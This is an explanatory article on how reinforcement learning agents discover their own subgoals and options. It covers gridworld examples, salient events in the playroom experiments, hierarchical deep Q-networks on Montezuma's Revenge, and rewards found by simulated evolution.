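# How learning agents discover their own goals and subtasks: salient events, evolved rewards, bottlenecks and empowerment

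## What does it mean for a learning agent to choose its own subtasks?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts on its surroundings and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. In most applications, a person sets the task by deciding what earns reward. But long tasks tend to contain shorter ones. Someone fetching a tool from the next room must first get to the door, and getting to the door is useful for any errand outside the room.

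Researchers studying subtask discovery ask how an agent could pick out such intermediate goals by itself and learn to reach them. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls agents "autotelic" if they learn to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still describes building such agents as a major open challenge.

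### A world of two rooms

A very small world is enough to show most of the ideas. It has two rooms of 10 by 10 cells, separated by a wall one cell thick with a single doorway in row 5.

```
S.........#..........
..........#..........
..........#..........
..........#..........
..........D..........
..........#..........
..........#..........
..........#..........
..........#..........
..........#.........G
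```

S is the start, G an example goal, D the doorway and # the wall. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. Here the state is the cell the agent is in, so there are 201 states. A *primitive action* takes one time step, and the agent has four of them: up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. In this example, reaching G earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other move earns 0.

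The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later reward counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The *value* of a state s under a policy π is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. With γ = 0.9, an agent at the doorway that takes a shortest path reaches G on its 15th move, so the doorway has a value of 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The start is 29 moves away and has a value of about 0.05. Values rise all the way to the goal. An agent that has the right values needs no map, because it can always step to the neighbouring cell with the highest one.

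It has to learn those values from experience, and a common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After a move that leads to state s′ and earns reward r, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. Each update moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A reward therefore affects the estimates backwards, one step at a time, starting with the cell beside the goal and then the cell before that.

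### Why random moves seldom get through the doorway

If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the agent first reaches G by chance. Until then, the agent has no reason to prefer one move over another. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) therefore models the agent's first attempt at a task as a random walk. It measures difficulty by the expected cover time, the average number of steps the walk needs to visit every state.

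A doorway makes such a walk very slow. If the agent picks each of the four moves with equal probability, then over a long stretch inside one room it spends about the same amount of time in each of the 100 cells. It is therefore in the cell next to the doorway on one step in a hundred, and only one move in four from there leads into the doorway, so it enters the doorway about once per 400 steps. Starting from a random cell in the left room, it takes about 700 steps on average to reach the doorway, while the shortest route averages 8. From the doorway, the agent is as likely to step back as to go on, so it needs about 1,100 steps on average in all to reach the right room, where G is still ten columns from the doorway.

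### Options, and how a subgoal becomes one

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the field its standard description of behaviours that last longer than one move. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world of states, actions and rewards in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) They called such a behaviour an *option*, and defined it by three parts:

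- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

For an option "go to the doorway", the set I could be the 100 cells of the left room, π a shortest path to D, and β equal to 1 at D and 0 in every cell of the left room. When the agent selects the option, it makes the move given by π, and β determines whether the option stops in the new cell. If the option continues, π gives the next move. Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe an option as a closed-loop control rule, which, unlike a memorised string of moves, responds to changes as they happen. If a gust of wind pushed the agent two cells off course, the policy would carry on from the new cell.

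A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step. The agent can therefore choose among moves and options together, and Q-learning needs only a small change to handle both. If option o starts in s, runs for k steps and stops in s′, the update becomes

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where r now stands for the discounted reward collected along the way.

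Given a *subgoal*, a state or event that the option should reach, the agent can learn the policy π as a small reinforcement learning problem, rather than having it written by hand. The agent treats reaching the subgoal as worth 1 and stopping any other way as worth 0, ends the option on arrival, and runs Q-learning on those rewards alone. Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, with two options per room, one for each exit. The agent moved entirely at random and the grid contained no goal, but the values for all eight options still approached their correct levels. This worked because Q-learning can learn about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another, so the agent can learn about many subgoals at once from a single stream of experience.

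In that experiment the researchers chose the hallways as subgoals, and they said they were leaving aside the question of where subgoals come from. Singh and colleagues noted that in most later work the system's designer also had to supply each option's starting states, stopping condition and reward.

### What a good option changes

The random agent in the two-room gridworld can be given one ready-made option, "go to the doorway", which it chooses with the same probability as each of its four moves. It makes four ordinary moves on average before picking the option, then walks about 8 steps, so it reaches the doorway after about 12 steps instead of 700. It enters the right room after about 21 steps instead of 1,100. This benefit for exploration depends on the choice of option. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) found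 that doorway options alone increased the average number of steps a random agent needed to travel between cells of a four-room grid.

Options also help an agent work out which of its past actions deserve credit for a reward. With single moves, the value of G has to pass back through 29 cells to reach S. Once the doorway has its value of 0.23, one 14-step run of the option from S carries that value back in a single update. Sutton and colleagues showed the effect with value iteration, a planning method that recomputes the value of every state in repeated sweeps, using a hallway cell as the goal. Correct values spread outwards by one cell per sweep with single moves, whereas with the hallway options the whole four-room grid had usable values after two sweeps, and the best policy was already available.

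They called that a particularly favourable case, since the goal was the target of some of the options. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem, because they stop only at hallways. A mixture of options and primitive actions still gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep, when primitive actions alone would have reached only the states within three steps of the goal. The learning experiments gave much the same results. Options brought the agent to the goal sooner even on its first attempt, but with the goal in mid-room, the agent that had only hallway options did worse in the long run.

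Extended actions can speed up both exploration and credit assignment, and the two effects are hard to tell apart in a learning curve. McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997) separated them in a simple example in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, where "macro-actions" is an older name for extended actions. Both effects were significant, and the effect on credit assignment appeared larger than the effect on exploration.

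The remaining benefit is transfer to new tasks. If G moves to another cell of the right room, every value that the agent learned for the old goal is out of date, but "go to the doorway" still works. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives transfer particular weight because finding good options can take more experience and computation than solving one task directly. The effort therefore makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks. The survey also points out that options do not improve the best achievable performance, since some policy over primitive actions is always optimal. Options help an agent reach a solution faster, though that solution is sometimes slightly worse.

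### Reward from outside and reward from inside

The agent uses the same learning rule for the reward of 1 for reaching G and the reward of 1 for reaching the doorway. The reward at G is *extrinsic* because it defines a task that somebody set from outside. The reward at the doorway is *intrinsic* because the agent generates it, and it stays the same whatever the task.

Both words come from psychology. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the observations that led to the distinction. Hungry rats will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. In a 1950 experiment, rhesus monkeys worked for many hours on a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food or water for it. The dominant theory of the time could not easily explain this behaviour, because it traced all motivation to bodily needs such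 as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed that animals have a general urge to become competent, or able to deal effectively with their surroundings. Barto takes competence to be a broad set of reusable skills, which is very close to a library of options. According to *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), most current theories of behaviour still treat maximising extrinsic reward as the top-level objective.

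In animals, extrinsic and intrinsic reward can't be distinguished by whether the reward comes from outside or inside the body, because the brain produces the reward signal in both cases. The textbook diagram of reinforcement learning places a "critic" in the environment that gives the agent rewards. But when a rat eats, its own brain produces the reward signal, and produces a different one when the rat is full. As Singh and colleagues put it, "The critic is in an animal's head." They and Barto therefore split the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the body. The internal environment is everything inside the body except the part that learns from reward, and it contains the critic. The internal environment turns external events, such as a pat on the head, into reward signals, and curiosity usually needs an external object to trigger it.

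Barto concludes that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum with no clean boundary. Some rewards, such as the reward for eating, are closely tied to survival and reproduction, while others, such as the reward for play, have a long and uncertain connection to them. The line is easier to draw for an artificial agent, because one can usually check whether a reward would change if the agent's users gave it a different task.

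### Which states, and in what order?

An agent with options and intrinsic reward has the means to learn any subtask it can specify, but it still has to choose which ones to learn. In *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, Mirolli and Baldassarre divide this choice into discovering which skills an agent might acquire and deciding which skill to train at a given time. They suggest that animals may use different mechanisms for the two, with discovery relying on signals about what the animal knows and the timing of practice relying on signals about what it can do.

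In the two-room gridworld, the agent needs a test that picks out D from the other 200 cells, preferably before anyone tells it about G. Without one, it could train a separate option for each of the 201 cells, but that is wasteful even here, since an option that ends two cells from the north wall helps with almost nothing. Training an option for every state becomes impossible when a state is a camera image or the positions of all of a robot's joints.

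The order in which an agent learns its subgoals matters even when the list of subgoals is already right. Suppose the agent must learn two options, one that ends at the doorway and one that ends in the far corner of the right room. If it starts with the corner, it spends most of its early practice wandering the left room and rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from. If it learns the doorway first, it can use that option as a single step while it practises reaching the corner. Once it reliably takes the shortest path to the doorway, further practice on that option teaches it nothing, so it also needs a way to tell when to move on.

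## Can a designer list the events worth learning to cause?

A designer can give an agent subgoals by building in a short list of *salient events*, which are changes in the world that the agent treats as interesting wherever it is. Singh and colleagues tried this in 2004 in a simulated playroom, where the salient events were changes in light and changes in sound. The agent had to work out for itself how to cause them.

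### The playroom

*Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Barto and Şimşek, 2005) describes the room as a grid of 5 by 5 cells containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two movable blocks and a toy monkey. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, which is like a cross-hair that it can leave on a spot. It can move the eye one cell at a time, or send it straight to the hand, the marker or a random object. It can also bring the hand or the marker to the eye. When the eye and the hand are both on an object, the agent can use it, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball. A kicked ball rolls in a straight line to the marker.

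Pressing the blue block starts music and pressing the red block stops it, but both blocks look grey in the dark. The bell rings when the ball hits it. After ringing, the bell jumps to a random neighbouring cell, and so does a block after a push, so a memorised string of moves would soon fail. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the bell rings while the music is playing and the room is dark. Singh and colleagues count 14 steps to make that happen:

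| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Turn the light on | eye to switch, hand to eye, flick switch |
| Start the music | eye to blue block, hand to eye, press block |
| Turn the light off | eye to switch, hand to eye, flick switch |
| Ring the bell | eye to bell, marker to eye, eye to ball, hand to ball, kick ball |

The agent has to turn the light on to find the blue block, then turn it off to frighten the monkey. With a ready-made option for each stage, it would need only four decisions.

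### How the agent learns to cause an event

The agent starts with no options and acts at random. After each action, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether a salient event has just happened. The first time the light comes on, the agent creates an option for turning on the light. The option can start in the state that the agent has just left, and it stops when the light comes on.
2. It also creates a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end if the agent starts it in a given state.
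3. It gives itself an intrinsic reward for the salient event, equal to τ[1 − P]. P is the probability of the event that the model predicted from the previous state, and τ is a constant that sets the size of intrinsic rewards.
4. It adds this reward to any extrinsic reward and updates its *behaviour values*, the Q-values that it uses to choose what to do next.
5. It updates the models and policies of all its options from the same experience, including options that it was not running. If the action led into a state where an option can start, the state it came from joins that option's initiation set.

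The agent can work out an option's value from the option's model, by combining the states where the option is likely to end with the values of those states. It can therefore revise the option's value without running the option.

Only the behaviour values include the intrinsic reward, which makes the agent seek out the light switch and practise. The option's own policy learns from a fixed reward for reaching its subgoal. Barto and Şimşek point out that this fixed reward has no direct effect on what the agent chooses to do.

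With τ = 1, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time the light comes on, because P is 0. It earns 0.5 for the same event once P has risen to 0.5, and 0.1 when P reaches 0.9. Singh and colleagues describe the agent as getting "bored" and moving on, but "bored" here means only that the agent now predicts the event well. If the light comes on from a state where the agent has never seen that happen, P for that state is still 0, so the agent earns the full reward again.

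P is a probability that the model discounts by how long the outcome takes. An event that is certain to follow on the next step therefore has a P of γ, the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the reward levels off at 0.1 rather than zero.

The same algorithm would work in the two-room gridworld if a designer hung a bell in the doorway. The agent would still wander for about 700 steps before the first ring, because nothing in the algorithm makes the first occurrence of an event more likely. It would then create an option that could at first start only in the cell beside the doorway. Neighbouring cells would join the initiation set as the agent passed through them, and the set would spread outward until it covered the whole room. Entering the doorway from the right room for the first time would earn the full reward again.

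### Simple events first

In the playroom, the agent learned the events in order of difficulty, although nobody had set an order. It turned the light on and off many times early in the run, until the reward had shrunk, and then moved on to harder events. It kept using the switch afterwards because the harder events required it. The agent mastered the most complex events after receiving few rewards for them. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that it was building on options it already had, and checked by inspecting the policies of the complex options.

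How long the agent keeps repeating an event depends partly on settings unrelated to it. In the companion paper *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (2004), Barto, Singh and Chentanez attribute the number of repetitions to the learning rate and the details of the agent's current values.

Singh and colleagues then added an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent that also had the intrinsic reward mechanism learned the task much faster than one with only the extrinsic reward. Learning was still slow by other standards, since the plot of how well the agent had learned each option covers 25 million actions in a room of 25 cells.

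### Was it the reward or the options?

One agent in that comparison had both intrinsic reward and options, while the other had neither. Because options alone can speed up learning, Barto and Şimşek added a third agent, which learned options for the salient events but received no intrinsic reward. The options gave a great advantage over primitive actions, and adding intrinsic reward brought no further improvement. A large weight on intrinsic reward slowed learning.

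They repeated the test in a simpler version of the room, with music as the only salient event, and averaged over 50 repetitions. Intrinsic reward now helped slightly at best, and performance fell as they raised τ from 1 to 5 to 10. The 2004 result is therefore good evidence for learning options that reach salient events, but weak evidence for using surprise to direct practice.

Barto and Şimşek found two faults in the intrinsic reward. The agent went on valuing actions that led to a salient event long after the reward for the event had faded. The reward also affected values only close to the event, so it did little to draw the agent from further away. The usual one-step updates may explain this second fault, since the reward can shrink before its effect has spread far. Şimşek's lecture slides, *Intrinsically Motivated RL*, describe a third fault, which is that the agent will pursue unpredictable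 events forever because its predictions of them never become accurate.

They also tried rewarding improvements in the option models instead of prediction errors. This helped the agent early in learning but distracted it later. Barto and Şimşek argued that speed on a single task is the wrong measure, because intrinsic motivation is supposed to build options for many future tasks, even if performance on the present one may suffer. This defence is reasonable, but neither playroom experiment measured performance across a series of different tasks.

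In *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, Soni and Singh put a robot dog in a play area four feet square and hardwired three salient events: getting hold of a ball, reaching a loudspeaker, and reaching the loudspeaker with the ball. The extrinsic task was to take the ball to the loudspeaker and then to the experimenter, who patted the robot on the back as a reward.

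Learning the three options during the task did not slow the robot much. When it started again with those options already learned, it soon worked out the task and then performed it fairly consistently, which shows that the options were worth keeping. But the robot reused them on the same task it had been practising when it learned them, and the plots show a single run of about half an hour for each condition.

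### What the list buys and what it costs

Hardwired salience is attractive because it does not depend on the task. The playroom agent's list has no entry specific to the monkey task, and it would work equally well for a task about the music. Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: A Promising Framework For Developmental Robot Learning*, compare such a list to the stimuli that animals have evolved to notice, such as the smell of food or the movement of a possible threat. These stimuli are specific to an animal's way of life but useful for many tasks within it.

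Barto later gave a reason to expect built-in rewards to be broad. Evolution can use only features that stay the same over many generations. It may draw an animal to the kind of place where food tends to be, but not to a particular location unless that location has provided food for many generations. By the same reasoning, "a change in the light" is a better entry for a designer's list than "Cell D", which would be useless in any building whose door is somewhere else.

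The list also keeps the number of options small and gives the agent an outline of the task. A diagram of the playroom in Şimşek's slides shows only whether the light, the music and the monkey's noise are on or off, and it has just six states. An agent with options for moving between these states has most of what it needs to frighten the monkey, and it has already learned those options because the designer chose light and sound as salient.

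This works because the important events in the playroom all change the light or make a sound. Stout and colleagues designed their test world the same way. It has two rooms with a door between them, and a simulated robot starts in the left room, in the dark, where it can see one glowing panel. That panel turns on the light, which reveals a second panel that opens the door. Opening the door sets off an alarm, and using the charger in the far room rings a bell and earns an extrinsic reward. The robot could switch the light on and off reliably after about 2,500 steps, and it discovered how to open the door and reach the charger at about 12,500.

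Nothing lights up or makes a sound in the plain two-room gridworld, so an agent with the playroom's list could walk through the doorway a thousand times without creating an option. A bell in the doorway would fix this, but the designer would already have to know that the doorway mattered. Barto, Singh and Chentanez ask only that intrinsic reward suggest good candidate activities and not miss too many, since later learning can sort out which ones are useful. A fixed list that meets this standard in one environment can miss every good candidate in another.

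Singh and colleagues described reward for unexpected salient events as one of the simplest possibilities, and said it could not explain what makes many kinds of exploration and manipulation interesting. They also called the playroom a toy domain. Stout and colleagues said they had supplied fairly high-level actions, such as approaching any visible object, and that nobody had yet tried to make the algorithm efficient.

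In *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007) argued that hardwired salient events limit an agent's autonomy, and proposed using simulated evolution to find replacements. They also objected that the existing systems could handle only abstract states and actions, as in a gridworld.

The Aibo experiment partly answers the second objection, since it used a real robot with noisy sensors. But Soni and Singh had reduced the robot's situation to two variables, one for the ball with six values and one for the robot's destination with five. The learning algorithm therefore worked with at most 30 states, far fewer than the two-room gridworld has. They had also programmed basic behaviours such as "approach ball" by hand.

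### Objects as goals in a video game

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea from small tables of states to screen images, and cited the salient events of Singh and colleagues as earlier work on the problem. It built on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the screen of a video game and estimates the Q-value of each action. The network replaces the table of values that suffices for a gridworld.

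Their *hierarchical deep Q-network*, or h-DQN, uses two such networks. The "meta-controller" takes the screen as input and picks a goal. The "controller" takes both the screen and the goal, and picks actions until it reaches the goal or the game ends. The meta-controller then picks another goal. A hand-written test checks whether the controller has reached its goal and, if so, gives it an intrinsic reward. The meta-controller learns only from the game's points, using an update much like the one for options, with goals in place of options. Because the goal is part of its input, the controller needs only one network for all goals, and what it learns on the way to one goal can help it reach another.

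Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the scheme, without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in the second state, and the attempt ends when it reaches the first. It earns 1 if it has visited the sixth state by then and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but trying to move right takes the agent left half the time. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning 0.01. With every state available as a goal, the hierarchical agent averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state on only one attempt in five.

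They then turned to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer moves through rooms full of ladders, traps and locked doors. In the first room, the player must climb down, cross to a key and carry it back to a door. The player earns 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, with no points before the key, and the basic DQN scored 0.

Here the goals were objects on the screen, such as the key, the doors and the ladders. Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector that supplied the candidate goals, and the controller earned its reward when the explorer reached the chosen object. The meta-controller picked goals at random for about 2.3 million steps while the controller practised. Both then trained together for another 2 million steps, and by the end the agent earned about 400 points per game, the combined value of the key and the door. It again learned easy goals, such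 as the middle ladder, before it learned to reach the key.

The intrinsic reward in this system does not fade as the agent improves. The agent stops pursuing a goal when the meta-controller learns that other goals bring more points, so what it practises depends much more on the extrinsic task than it did in the playroom. The designer now decides what counts as an object instead of choosing kinds of sensation. Kulkarni and colleagues' list of what the system still needed to play the whole game began with automatic object discovery and also included a short-term memory and a way to interrupt a running option.

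### What has overtaken the 400 points

Other methods passed this score within months, without a list of objects. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave an agent extra reward for situations it had rarely seen. With this bonus, the agent had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames of play, compared with two without it. Its average score reached 3,439 after 100 million frames.

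*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that remembers the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It averaged 43,763 points, or 666,474 when its designers built in knowledge of the game. Its best run passed 18 million, compared with a human record of about 1.2 million. *First return, then explore* (2020) also reported scores well above the human record.

The first room is a small part of the game. Finishing the first level requires collecting three of its four keys and visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which uses options that the agent finds for itself.

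Researchers still write lists of events for the first room. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the controller network of Kulkarni and colleagues with five hand-defined facts, four about where the explorer is and one about the key. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the game into eight milestones, from reaching the foot of the first ladder to leaving the room. It also fixes their order, and the agent gets no credit for completing a milestone early.

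Agents built on language models can now draw up such steps themselves. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents given the single goal of defeating the game's final dragon. The agents planned the intermediate steps themselves and finished in just over 27 hours. Satinder Singh, one of the three researchers, also worked on the playroom.

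## Can evolution find the rewards that a designer would otherwise write?

Natural selection gave animals their built-in interests, and researchers can imitate that process in simulation. They give each agent in a population a slightly different internal reward, let the agents learn, and base the next generation on those that did best.

The procedure nests one search inside another. The outer search is for a good reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation. It scores each candidate by *fitness*, which is how well an agent with that reward function does over its whole life. In the inner search, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward it inherited, without access to the fitness score. A reward signal from the outer search is called an *evolved reinforcer*.

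The idea goes back at least to 1991. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, list David Ackley and Michael Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* among the early searches of this kind. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures lived among food, predators and obstacles, and each inherited two neural networks. One network scored how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learning adjusted it to reach higher-scoring situations. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived longer than populations that could do only one.

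### A robot with a childhood

Schembri and colleagues used the same division of labour to replace hardwired salient events. *Deciding Which Skill to Learn When* (Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) describes their system in detail. A simulated two-wheeled robot drives around a walled arena with a red, green and blue pattern on the floor. Its downward-facing camera provides 12 coarse pixels, each with a red, green and blue value.

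The robot's life has two phases. In childhood it has no task and can drive anywhere. In adulthood it has six subtasks, and in each it starts at a particular place and earns an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching another.

Three "experts" share control of the robot. An expert is a small learning agent that turns the camera image into wheel commands, and each has its own reinforcer, a simple neural network that turns the image into a reward between −1 and 1. A "selector" decides at every time step which expert drives. The whole cycle runs as follows:

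1. A genetic algorithm, a search method that copies the best candidates with random changes, sets the connection weights of the reinforcers.
2. During childhood, the expert in control learns from its reinforcer. It compares what happened with what it expected, using the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reinforcer's output and V is the expert's own estimate of value. A positive δ makes the action it has just taken more likely, and a negative δ makes it less likely.
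3. The selector also learns during childhood, from a signal that is high when the chosen expert is improving.
4. In adulthood, the experts stop learning. The selector starts each subtask with new random weights and learns from the extrinsic reward which expert to use where.
5. The robot's average performance on the six subtasks becomes its fitness, which the genetic algorithm uses to produce the next set of reinforcers.

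The experts often acquired recognisable skills, even though the designers did not specify what the reinforcers should reward. Some experts followed one colour, while others followed two colours and avoided the third. One robot moved at random early in childhood, but by the end of childhood it was driving a regular circuit and changing experts as the floor changed colour. In adulthood it only had to learn which expert to use on each colour and where to switch. In other runs the division of labour was harder to describe, but the robots learned their adult tasks about as fast.

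### Is it easier to evolve a reward or a behaviour?

The genetic algorithm could instead have set the experts' behaviour directly. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in an Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning Robot*, compared these possibilities. Baldassarre and Mirolli give the approximate number of generations that each version needed to perform well:

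| What evolved | What the robot learned in its lifetime | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcers | Experts and selector | 5 |
| Experts | Selector | 40 |
| Experts and selector | Nothing | 80 |

Their explanation is that a criterion for good behaviour is easier to evolve than the behaviour itself. A reinforcer that favours red can be very simple, while an expert that follows red must set suitable wheel speeds for every image it might see.

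Generations are a poor measure of simulation time, however, because a generation takes longer to simulate if every robot in it has to learn through a childhood. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) notes that if each newborn robot tests N controllers, the search needs N times as many tests as evolution without learning. The advantage of 5 generations over 40 could therefore shrink or disappear if measured in simulated time.

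The evolved robots also learned their adult tasks in about a quarter of the time a robot needed to learn each task from scratch, not counting the time spent on childhood and evolution. The test used the same six subtasks that had determined fitness, so the result shows that evolution prepared the robots well for those six, but not how well they would learn others.

### What counts as the best reward function?

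In 2010 Singh and colleagues, now working with Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg as well as Barto, gave the outer search a general definition. It needs a learning agent A, a set R of reward functions that A could use, a distribution P of worlds in which it might live, and a fitness function F. The optimal reward function is

r⋆ = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)], with M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here M is a world drawn from P, and h is the complete history of A's life in M as A learns from reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the worlds and over chance events within them. The best r in R is the one with the highest average fitness.

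R includes the *fitness-based* reward, which rewards exactly what counts towards fitness. If fitness is the number of meals eaten, the agent earns reward for each meal and nothing else. Because this reward is a candidate, r⋆ can never do worse than it on average. r⋆ can do better only if some other reward in R leads the agent to eat more meals than a reward for meals would.

An agent would do as well as possible with the fitness-based reward if it could observe everything relevant, its world stayed the same, and it lived long enough to finish learning. Real agents have short lives and limited senses, so a different reward can lead them to higher fitness. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for such limits.

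They also expected the reward function to capture what is the same in every world, and the values an agent learns during its life to capture what is particular to its own world. They tested this in two small worlds.

### Rewarding an agent for opening boxes

The first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four areas by barriers with gaps in them. Two boxes stayed in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life, so there were six possible layouts. The agent could move, open a box or eat, and its fitness was the number of times it ate.

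A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, at which point the food escaped, so the agent had to eat during the half-open step. An open box closed with probability 0.1 on each step, and then contained food again. The agent was satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time.

The agent learned by Q-learning. Its reward could depend on its hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location, so no reward function could reward it just for being in a particular corner. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds. They wanted to see what a good reward looked like and did not care how efficiently they found it, so they did not use a genetic algorithm here.

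They ran the search under two conditions. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. Barto and colleagues give the winning reward functions:

| Agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
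| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating has the highest reward in both columns. When food is available throughout, the agent also receives 0.1 or 0.2 just for opening a box, which adds nothing to its fitness unless it then eats. When food is delayed, the reward is −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 for every other hungry state. The agent therefore does best to keep opening boxes even while they are empty. By the time food appears, it has already learned where its boxes are and how to get to them.

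In both conditions, agents with the winning reward ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward. They ran back and forth between the boxes, opening each in turn, while the others mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running worked better because an open box took 10 steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even longer, but those agents neglected to eat, so a stronger reward for opening boxes would not have helped.

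The small penalties for being hungry also matter. All the agent's Q-values start close to zero. If every ordinary step gives a reward of −0.01, an action's value falls below zero once the agent has tried it, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. The best fitness-based reward also used a small penalty, which explains much of its success. Agents that earned reward for meals and exactly 0 otherwise did far worse than those with the winning reward.

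The same trick would help in the two-room gridworld. A small penalty per move would make the agent prefer moves it had made less often, so it would cover the left room more systematically than a random walk.

### Rewarding an agent for searching

In the second experiment, the agent lived in a 3-by-3 grid whose rows were corridors with dead ends on the right. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when they were in the same cell, and its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

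Instead of using Q-learning, this agent built a model of what each action led to and planned the best policy from that model after every step. The model wrongly treated the agent's current observation as a complete description of the world, when where the worm might be also depended on which corridors the agent had already checked. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food in places where the agent had found it before.

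They searched over rewards of the form

r(s, a) = β₁ · φ₁(s) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where φ₁ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term is 0 for an action the agent repeats at once, 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, and close to 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. The search set the weights β₁ and β₂.

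| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done recently) | Worms eaten, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. It got stuck, usually where its faulty model predicted food, and got no reward for looking elsewhere. An agent that moved at random did much better, simply because it never stopped moving. The best reward could give an agent far more for an action it had not taken for a long time than for eating a worm. With this reward, the agent kept moving through the corridors systematically and ate nearly seven times as many worms as the random one.

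The evolved reward made up for only part of the agent's weakness, and a better memory would have helped more. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need about nine steps per worm, including the moves between corridor ends and the bite, so it could eat about 1,150 worms in a lifetime.

Both experiments change what the agent ultimately tries to do, unlike the common technique of *shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different Q-values, and the effect fades as the agent learns. A fading effect would be little use in the foraging world, where the agent has to keep searching throughout its life. It would help an agent that must keep opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps only if it faded slowly enough.

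### From a reward to a subgoal

A reward function alone does not give an agent a subtask, because an option also needs a stopping condition, and none of the evolved rewards includes one. In Schembri and colleagues' robot, a reinforcer assigns a number to every camera image, and the selector determines when another expert takes control. The agent in the boxes world has no options, only a single policy for its whole life.

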